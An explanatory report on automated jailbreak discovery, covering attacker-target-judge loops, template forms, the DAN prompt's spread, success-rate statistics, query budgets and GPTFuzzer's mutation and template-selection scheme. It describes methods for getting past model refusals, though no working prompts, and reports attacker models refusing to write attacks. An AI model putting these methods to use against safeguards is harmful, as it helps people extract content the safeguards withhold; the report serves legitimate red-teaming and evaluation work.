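# Using language models to discover jailbreak prompt templates

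## Jailbreak templates and the attacker, target and judge models

A jailbreak template is a reusable piece of text that gets a safety-trained language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the first templates by hand and shared them on forums. Language models now do much of this work. An attacker model writes and revises prompts, a target model responds to them, and a judge model classifies whether the target's response breaks its rules. Developers run these searches to find weaknesses in their own models, and outside testers run them to compare different companies' safeguards.

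A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it, which doesn't reliably teach it to refuse requests. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Developers collect harmful requests, including some attacks they devised themselves, then reward the model for refusing and penalise it for complying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers still routinely find new attacks that work on new models.

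A refusal is therefore a learned tendency with exceptions, and a jailbreak is a prompt built to exploit one of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received 264 harmful requests in plain wording, then the same requests reworked by eleven known attacks. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. The results varied widely between models. The unsafe share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones, perhaps because they detected the jailbreak format and refused for that reason alone.

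### Prompts, templates, tactics and chat templates

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model never to name a colour. Naming the colour of a ripe banana is one behaviour, a specific thing the model should refuse to do. A prompt is the exact text a tester sends on one occasion. A template is prompt text with a place for the request, such as a scene in which a paint shop clerk answers a customer, with the customer's question left blank. The tester can reuse that scene to ask about bananas, post boxes or the sky. The tactic is the general idea behind the scene, here role-play, which many other scenes could also use.

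Researchers use different names for these levels. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "jailbreak strategy" for what this report calls a tactic, a pattern that many prompts share. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts from the "primitive", a single technique such as a persona, an encoding or a false claim of authority. Several primitives together make a composite, and a composite with every detail of wording and format settled is a variant, which the researchers run and score. Their 67 primitives yield more than 10^8 variants, even with at most one encoding or similar transformation in each, so a developer who has blocked many variants may not have dealt with any of the primitives.

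Some templates, called universal jailbreaks, work with little change on most behaviours in a test set. The threshold for "most" is a matter of choice. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% within at least one subject area, such as cyberattacks.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. A chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence and adds markers for who is speaking. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the chat template into five parts: the system message with its standing instructions, the user's and assistant's messages, the role markers, the delimiters between sections, and a hint that shows where the model's reply should begin. Its attack alters these parts, whereas a jailbreak template normally sits inside the messages and leaves the formatting alone.

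### Three ways to join a request to a template

Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, represent a finished jailbreak prompt as p = T(q), where q is the harmful request and T is the template. They distinguish three forms of T.

A fixed template is constant text with one slot, where the tester pastes the request. Anyone with the template and the list of requests can rebuild exactly the same prompts. Each prompt also contains the request word for word, so it is clear what the tester asked. However, hundreds of prompts from one template differ only in a line or so, and a model trained on them may learn to recognise the template's text.

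With a dynamic template, a language model writes the whole text anew for each request. The resulting prompts are more varied and closer to what attackers use in practice, but a second run produces different text, and the writing model may make the request vaguer or milder. Kim and colleagues sorted 1,500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of model-written attacks, by type of harm. Few of the prompts covered subjects that tend to trigger strong safety responses in a model, such as sexual content. A target can therefore look safe on such a subject because it was barely tested on it.

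Kim and colleagues propose the embedded form, in which a model receives a known template and a request, then rewrites the template so that the request runs through it at several points while the layout stays recognisable. For example, a template set in a paint shop might become one set in a greengrocer's, where the clerk and customer discuss how to tell when a banana is ripe. Kim and colleagues combined 20 templates with 22 requests and got 440 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused to rewrite the template 119 times when given only a bare instruction, but four rounds of added instructions reduced the refusals to zero. On a numerical measure of meaning, the prompts from one embedded template varied about five times as much as those from one fixed template.

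In exchange, the embedded form loses some clarity. When GPT-4o read the finished prompts and was asked to pick the original request from the list of 22, it chose correctly 86.59% of the time, so the intent had become hard to identify in roughly one prompt in seven. A tester who wants others to repeat the work must also store every finished prompt, because the template alone no longer determines the prompt's wording.

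The evidence that embedded templates attack better than WildJailbreak prompts is weak. The paper's "attack success rate" is an average grade from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance), and the embedded prompts averaged 2.40 against 2.29 for WildJailbreak. A larger share of the WildJailbreak prompts got full compliance. The same model, GPT-4o, wrote the embedded prompts, answered them and graded the answers.

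### From shared prompts to automated search

The best-known early template is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which cast ChatGPT as a character free of its maker's rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced its spread. The earliest version in the researchers' data appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants were appearing in other Reddit groups and on the chat platform Discord. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by the number of single-character edits separating one text from another, which produced 131 families, only 11 of them with nine or more members. Because the grouping is based on wording, a family is roughly one template with its variants, and several of the large families use the same tactic of giving the model a character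 who need not obey.

Most of the accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once (632 of 803), but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families, asking 390 forbidden questions five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the average prompt obtained an answer 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. These rates somewhat overstate the prompts' effect, because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice that the models often answered without any jailbreak. An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 reduced the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, success rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three years later, Timm and colleagues assume that companies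 have patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they take only the mechanism from public sources and rebuild it in new text.

Testing by hand works poorly here because every model update makes the old results outdated and a small change of wording can get around a fix, so the tester has to try many wordings again each time. Even 55 prompts produced more replies than a small team could read. In the user study of *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people of varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks by hand, and the researchers then used what they learned to build a prototype that generates them automatically.

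Human expertise still helps considerably. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their primitives and 500 guided by experts. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided set contained 385 and 231. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not test any method that adjusts an attack to the target's replies, so the results do not show how those two models would fare against such methods.

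### The loop

Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model can write test prompts for another. Xu and colleagues describe the form that later systems usually take, with a human-written template as the seed, or starting point:

1. The tester chooses a behaviour and gives it to the attacker model, along with any seed.
2. The attacker proposes a prompt, or a template that a program then fills in.
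3. The target replies. In the usual black-box setting the attacker sees this reply and nothing of the target's inner workings.
4. The judge compares the reply with the original request and gives a score, either pass or fail or a grade.
5. The program stores the prompt, the reply and the score. If the attempt failed, it passes the reply and usually the score back to the attacker, which writes a new version.

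The cycle stops when an attack succeeds or the query budget (the number of prompts the attacker may send) runs out. If the colour model responds to the paint-shop scene by apologising and changing the subject, the attacker can infer that the scene was too transparent and try another. Without this feedback to the attacker in the last step, the attack is static, in Timm and colleagues' terms, even if a language model wrote it.

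The attacker's task also has a compact mathematical form. Let D be the distribution of requests to test, π the attacker's way of producing prompts, L the target and J the judge. The attacker looks for the π that maximises

E[ J(r, q) ], with q drawn from D, p from π(· | q), and r from L(· | p).

The formula averages the judge's score over many rounds. In each round, a request q is drawn from D, the attacker writes a prompt p for it, and the target produces a reply r. In a search for templates, p = T(q) and the search runs over T, so a single template has to score well across all of D, which makes it reusable. The formula has no term for variety, so an attacker that finds one good template and repeats it forever fully meets the objective.

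If J gives only 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability that J gives 1. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this the attack success probability and treat any measured success rate as an estimate of it. They also distinguish J from the tester's actual standard, which J only approximates. A search that maximises J can therefore exploit the judge's errors as well as the target's.

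### Success rates and repeated attempts

"Attack success rate" can refer to several different fractions. Suppose an experiment tries four templates on each of ten questions about colours and samples five replies to each combination, which makes 200 attempts. If the judge records 30 failures of the target, the rate per attempt is 15%. If those failures fall on six of the ten questions, the rate per behaviour is 60%, because each question is one behaviour and counts as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the best template causes failures on four questions, its own rate per behaviour is 40%, well below what a universal jailbreak would achieve.

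Published figures are mostly rates per behaviour, though, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name suggests a share of attacks. The difference matters because a rate per behaviour climbs with the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, this gives about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. In it, the researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, which drew that many replies to each request, and 31% for a rival method, which they judged on one reply per request.

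Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 harmful requests with no template. With one reply per request, their judge model recorded no successes. With 100 replies per request, it recorded at least one success on half of the requests, though an informal check by hand found about 42%. A template's contribution is therefore only what it adds to plain repetition with the same number of tries. The number of tries given to each attack can also change which one looks better. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a nested-fiction template. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the fiction template's replies from one to five and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches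 to one, the template's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays constant, but both assumptions fail easily. In one case in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a template produced a single identical prompt per behaviour and the target ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its replies. A hundred draws were then close to one draw repeated. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies per behaviour and dividing by the number of draws; a median near 1 means that the attempts differed. The loop breaks both assumptions, since each new prompt depends on the last reply and p shifts as the attacker learns.

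Behaviours also differ in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula gives the wrong success rate for repeated attempts on the same request. Suppose half the behaviours can never be elicited and each attempt on the other half succeeds with probability 20%. The average p is 10%, for which the formula predicts success on 65% of behaviours after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because no number of attempts helps with the first half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the same effect in real data. On any single jailbreaking prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but for most models the average over prompts falls far more slowly, following a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation in p between requests with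 a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average p is still correct if every attempt goes to a fresh request picked at random.

A tester who has kept all the replies can avoid assuming anything about p. If M replies to a behaviour are on file and c of them are successes, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success is exactly

1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k),

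where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester computes this for each behaviour and then averages. For k larger than M the file has nothing more to offer, and any estimate again rests on a model of how p varies.

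## Choosing what to test, the attacker model and the query budget

Before the search starts, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure, how much of the target the attacker may see, which model will attack and how many prompts it may send. Each decision can change the success rate by tens of percentage points even if the target stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly argues that harm rates in general depend on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model.

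### A list of behaviours or a written policy

Most testers use a fixed list of behaviours, such as the one in HarmBench, a public benchmark that describes each behaviour in a sentence or so. Because everyone who uses the list tests the same behaviours, they can compare two models, or one model before and after an update.

Many lists of harmful requests contain poor items. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*,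 wrote their own list after finding that the established ones contained duplicates, requests for videos, and statements that weren't requests.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, objects even to well-made lists of behaviours. No list can cover every risk, and a list goes out of date when the developer's rules change. If the developer trains the target on the listed behaviours, a higher refusal rate may only show that the target has memorised them. A single success rate also doesn't show whether the successful prompts are varied or whether a real user would write them.

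They propose written policies instead, such as the one behind Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which defines 14 categories including violent crimes, privacy and elections. The attacker receives the definition of a category and may try to elicit any violation of it. For the model that must never name a colour, the policy would be that one rule, and the attacker would have to think of examples such as bananas and post boxes by itself.

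Without a list, the tester can no longer report the share of behaviours broken. Hu and colleagues count the categories that the attacker can break often:

policy coverage = (1/P) Σ 1(x_p > N).

P is the number of categories, x_p is the number of distinct successful prompts for category p, and 1(x_p > N) equals 1 if x_p exceeds the threshold N and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 generated prompts per category and N = 1,000, the attacker covers a category when more than 10% of its prompts succeed, not counting near-copies of earlier successes. The measure counts types of harm, so an attacker could reach full policy coverage with a single tactic. Hu and colleagues therefore also count the topics among the successful prompts and measure how closely the prompts resemble those of real users.

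Their attack, also called Jailbreak-Zero, uses no human-written tactics. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, writes 1,000 prompts for each behaviour in one batch. Two smaller open-weight models stand in for the target, and each answers every prompt five times. A classifier scores these answers, and the 30 best prompts go to the real target. With 30 tries per behaviour, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

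In the policy test, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and a prompt succeeded only if all five sampled replies broke the policy. The attacker covered 9 of the 14 categories, and on average 21.1% of its prompts succeeded. Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker to prefer prompts like its successes over prompts like its failures. This raised coverage to 13 categories and average success to 56.2%, but the average number of topics per category fell from 196 to 182. When they removed similar examples from the training data, the number of topics rose to 346, but the attacker covered one fewer category and its success rate fell by about four percentage points. Removing similar examples therefore suits a tester who wants varied attacks better than one who wants the highest success rate.

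A policy lets the attacker choose the easiest violation in each category, and some categories are broad. Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category, for example, includes ordinary financial, medical and legal advice, so a high success rate there may reflect mild violations. Two searches will also usually find different violations, which makes models harder to compare. It seems sensible to search with a policy and to compare models on a checked list that the developer hasn't trained on.

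With either choice, the tester should write the scoring rules before reading any replies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this. Graders first score the request from the prompt alone, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brings the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, so a target can't pass by refusing everything.

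### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the least access sees only the target's replies, like an ordinary user of a chat product or a customer who sends prompts through the developer's API. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. With these, an attacker can tell when a change of wording made compliance more likely, even if the target still refused. An attacker who has the model's weights, from downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, can calculate how each part of the prompt affects the chance of compliance.

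More access usually makes an attack stronger. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models that work only from the target's replies typically do worse than algorithms that use its weights. But these algorithms often produce gibberish strings that may not work on other models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, succeeded on 12.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 3.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

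Someone with a model's weights may not need a jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. A template search on an open-weight model therefore measures what users of a hosted copy could do, but not the worst that someone with their own copy could do.

By using stand-in models, Jailbreak-Zero mimics an attacker who practises offline and sends the real target only a few prompts, which gives the developer little chance to notice. This works because many prompts transfer between models. In tests on five open-weight models, Hu and colleagues found that 61% to 89% of the prompts that broke one model also broke another.

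The tester must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including any filters around it. Jailbreak-Zero's attack success rate on GPT-5 was 23% with low reasoning effort and 0% with medium effort. At medium effort, however, the interface returned an error message instead of a model reply for most prompts. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate filter. If so, the 0% reflects the product's protection and is little evidence of the model's own tendency to refuse.

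Test settings also need to be held constant. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, standardises the test procedure because results vary widely with the system message and the sampling method. Chouldechova and colleagues show how differences in sampling settings can mislead. When they varied these settings for Llama 2, the success rate on a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more of the requests gained a small chance of success.

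### Choosing the attacker model

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before they reply, can run jailbreaks without human help. The study used four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B), nine target models and 70 harmful requests. Each attacker received the request, a list of tactics, and instructions to persuade the target over ten turns. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

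The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of its 36 conversations, one for each pairing of attacker and target, produced a top-scoring reply. The rates for individual targets are more useful, though each still combines four attackers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to 2.86% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, without an attacker, no target's rate exceeded 4.28%.

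The choice of attacker mattered just as much. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring reply for 90% of the requests and Qwen3 for only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or started trying to prevent a jailbreak. In the journal version of the study, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fifth attacker, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and tested it on a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies received the top score, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is essential. One model is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as DeepSeek-V3's average harm score of 0.885 was higher than Qwen3's 0.55. The attackers mostly used the tactics in their instructions, so the study is better evidence that models can apply known tactics than that they can invent new ones.

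Panfilov and colleagues studied attacker strength more systematically, with over 600 pairs of attacker and target. They ran four published attack methods on 50 HarmBench behaviours, counted a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, and kept the best method for each pair. They measured the attackers' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Success rate was more closely related to scores on the social science questions than on the science and engineering ones, perhaps because persuasion depends on similar skills to social science.

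For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The typical fitted relationship for the success rate s was

logit(s) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Two equally capable models have a gap of zero, which gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 8% of behaviours against a target that scores 80%. If the scores were reversed, it would succeed on about 71%. A low success rate from a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe, and an old result becomes weaker evidence each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

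The curve is a rough guide. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. The curve also leaves out attackers trained specifically for jailbreaking, which may be far better at it than their general ability suggests. The choice of attacker also mattered in Jailbreak-Zero. When Hu and colleagues replaced Gemma with the older Vicuna 13B, success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96.0% to 30.5%. Giving Gemma the instructions from a rival method barely changed its success rate.

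### Attackers that refuse to attack

Capable models have usually had safety training, so they may refuse to write attacks. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests, and the researchers trained a Llama model as a dedicated attacker instead. Even that model sometimes refused or drifted from its task in longer conversations. A model can also start refusing to attack during training, as a Llama model did in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trained a single model to both attack and defend. Qwen models in the same study refused less than 0.11% of the time.

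Refusals by the attacker model distort the success rate. Suppose an attacker receives 100 behaviours, refuses to work on 85 and breaks the target on 6 of the other 15. The success rate is 6% if the tester counts refusals as failed attacks, and 40% if the tester leaves them out. If the attacker refused the most dangerous requests, both figures are misleading, because the search never tested the target where a failure would matter most. In experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after the target had begun to comply, which reduced the harm scores for the rest of the conversation.

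Testers used to avoid refusals by choosing attacker models with little safety training, such as Vicuna, but these are weak by current standards. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from stronger models so that differences in willingness wouldn't be mistaken for differences in skill. Sometimes an honest description of the work is enough to avoid refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no refusals in 400 runs with four models, which were told that they were carrying out authorised penetration testing, a simulated break-in to a computer system. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet, but an audit showed that all 91 "refusals" were capacity failures in the interface. The tester's log should therefore distinguish refusals by the attacker, refusals by the target and technical errors.

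### The query budget

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 120 attempts, but only 26% in 30. Two testers could therefore report 70% and 26% for the same attack on the same target. Nobody can reliably convert one figure into the other, because real attempts are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed.

A fair comparison gives each attacker the same query budget. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) gave two attackers 120 samples each. One kept sampling from the same model, while the other updated its parameters during the attack on each behaviour. Their average success rates were 55.9% and 72.4%, respectively. If all behaviours were equally difficult and attempts independent, the first attacker would have needed about 189 samples to match the second, so allowing it 200 would have hidden the improvement.

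The tester also has to decide what counts toward the query budget. Jailbreak-Zero sends 30 prompts per behaviour to the target, but first generates 1,000 prompts and 10,000 replies from the stand-in models. Hu and colleagues compared it with PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two methods that revise prompts step by step, using Gemma as the attacker for all three. They first gave each method the same number of attacker calls, then the same number of tokens, counting each output token as three. The table gives success rates per behaviour.

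| Method | GPT-4o, equal calls | Claude 3.5, equal calls | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% | 86.5% | 37.0% |

PAIR loses 17.5 points on GPT-4o only because the budget is measured in tokens. Tokens are the natural unit for an attacker who pays for computing time, but for one who risks a ban after too many suspicious prompts, the natural unit is the number of prompts sent to the target. Neither comparison holds that number equal.

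*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports the average number of queries per success alongside the success rate. The average leaves out behaviours the attack never succeeded on, so an attack that works only on easy behaviours can look very efficient. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries, with a curve for simply repeating the unmodified request, is more informative. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature and recorded at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge, and most of the others were below 60%.

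The query budget also limits how much a tester can conclude from finding no failures. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a target fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts. Kaur calculates that 138 independent prompts without a failure halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 prompts without a failure only multiply the odds by 0.77. Prompts from one template are far from independent, so a repetitive search gives weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

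A larger budget or a stronger attacker doesn't always give more information. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign had a 90% chance against both, a failure would not change those odds. The best budget for comparing models is one at which their chances of being broken still differ, whereas a search for as many templates as possible should use as many queries as the tester can run.

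### Storing, disclosing and publishing the findings

A successful search produces working templates and harmful replies from the target. The tester should restrict access to both and store them separately, since someone fixing a template rarely needs to read a dangerous answer. The tester should protect an attacker model without refusals in the same way. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models, for internal use only.

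Outside testers should tell the developer before they publish and allow time for a fix. A useful report includes the exact prompts, the target's version and settings, the number of attempts and the replies, so that the developer can reproduce the failure. Sometimes testers need to tell more than one company. GPT-Red also found flaws in a vending-machine agent from another company, Andon Labs, and The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI says it has disclosed them. Testers and developers can also work together before a product's release. OpenAI gave CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, early access to its ChatGPT Agent so that CAISI's experts could learn how the system worked before they attacked it.

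Publishing the templates themselves is harder to justify. Publication lets other researchers check the judge's decisions and repeat the test, and it lets developers who received no private report examine their own models. Withholding the text may also delay attackers only briefly if a capable model can write something similar from a description of the tactic. But a template is designed to be reused, so publishing even one can help many people with many harmful requests. Developers can update a hosted model, but they can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publication also spoils the template as a test item, because later models may train on it.

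The case for publishing is strongest for methods, success rates and templates that no longer work, and weakest for a universal jailbreak that still works. Hu and colleagues released code and described their method in full, but included only a few attack examples, on less sensitive subjects. They don't plan to release the trained attacker's weights if doing so would make attacks materially easier. If other researchers need the weights to reproduce the results, Hu and colleagues would consider sharing them, but only with people whose identity they have verified.

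## Generating attack prompts from scratch and mutating human-written templates

A search starts with candidate prompts, which the attacker model can write from a short instruction or create by altering templates that people have written. Writing from scratch requires no knowledge of existing jailbreaks, but most of the prompts fail. Altering known templates reuses tactics that have worked before, but the results tend to resemble the originals.

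### Writing test questions from scratch

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that made a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it, trained on labelled conversations, judged the replies. The researchers compared four ways of generating questions.

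The simplest method was zero-shot generation, which uses no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" followed by the number 1, and it continued with a question. They sampled repeatedly to collect 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

Few-shot generation adds five of these questions to the list as examples before Gopher writes another. The researchers chose the examples at random but strongly favoured successful ones. A question's chance of being chosen was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply to it was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. Few-shot generation raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied as before.

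For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. Its new questions drew such replies about as often as the few-shot questions did, but were less varied.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Here the attacker wrote a question, received a reward that rose with r, and adjusted its parameters to make highly rewarded questions more likely. To stop the attacker from settling on one good question, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the model's initial word choices. The training minimised

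(1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss) + α × (penalty).

With α = 0.3, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often worked. With α = 0.4, the questions succeeded less often but were about as effective and varied as those written by paid human testers. Later systems such as *Auto-RT* also use reinforcement learning to search for jailbreaks.

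Perez and colleagues measured variety by checking how many word sequences each question shared with 1,000 others. No method came first on both success and variety. The success rates also measure different things, since the 3.7% reflects how the chatbot handles a broad sample of small talk and the 40% mostly reflects how well the attacker learned to exploit one weakness.

The study looked for ordinary questions that draw harmful replies, not for jailbreak templates. Only 2.3% of the zero-shot questions were themselves offensive. In one experiment the attacker did write reusable questions with a slot for the name of a social group, but the researchers used them to compare how the chatbot talked about different groups. Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero later applied zero-shot generation to jailbreaks, with a much stronger attacker.

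### GPTFuzzer's cycle

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, started from human-written templates instead. They borrowed the idea of fuzzing from software testing, where a tester feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Their seeds were 77 templates collected from the internet, each with a slot for a question. The search repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses a template from a pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
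2. It picks a mutation operator, an instruction that tells ChatGPT how to turn the template into a new one.
3. It fills the slot with a harmful question. In a search for universal templates, it makes one prompt for each of 100 questions.
4. The target answers each prompt.
5. A small classifier, trained on 7,700 hand-labelled replies, judges the answers. The template's reward is the share of answers that it marks as jailbroken.
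6. If at least one answer counts as a success, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it.

Five operators mutate the templates. "Generate" creates a template in the same style with different content, and "crossover" combines two templates. "Expand" adds text at the beginning, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewords it without changing its meaning. For the colour model's paint-shop scene, "generate" might produce a scene at a florist's, whereas "rephrase" would keep the shop and the clerk. ChatGPT samples its output at random, so the same operator can produce many mutants from one template.

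The target's replies affect only the reward. ChatGPT never receives them, unlike the attacker in PAIR, which revises its prompt in response to each reply.

### Choosing which template to mutate

Some templates produce much better mutants than others, so choosing at random wastes queries. But a program that always chose the template with the best record would never find out whether a neglected one could lead to something better. Yu and colleagues build on a standard formula, the upper confidence bound, which gives each template a score:

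score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The program picks the template with the highest score. The first term favours templates with a high average reward, and the second adds a bonus for templates the program has chosen only a few times.

Suppose a search against the colour model has run for 20 rounds with three seeds, and c is 0.5.

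| Seed | Times chosen | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint shop | 12 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Quiz show | 6 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Translation exercise | 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The program picks the paint shop. If the new mutant fails on every question, the paint shop's average reward falls to 0.46 and its score to 0.79, so the program picks the translation exercise next, which still scores 0.81 despite its poor record. With c set to 1, the bonus would have counted for more and the program would have picked the translation exercise immediately.

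The formula can still concentrate on the descendants of one early success. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues arrange the pool as a family tree, with each mutant below its parent. The program starts at the top and moves to the child with the highest score at each level until it reaches a template without children. At each step it may also stop early, with probability p, so that older templates can produce more mutants. A successful mutant then earns

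max(reward − αd, β),

where d is the number of points on the path through the tree, including the starting point, and every template on the path receives the credit. Subtracting αd makes long lines of descent less attractive, and β guarantees some credit for any success.

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, sets p and α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. With d = 3, a mutant that succeeds on 60% of the questions earns 0.3, but mutants that succeed on 50% and on 1% both earn 0.2. The rule therefore barely separates weak mutants from fairly good ones.

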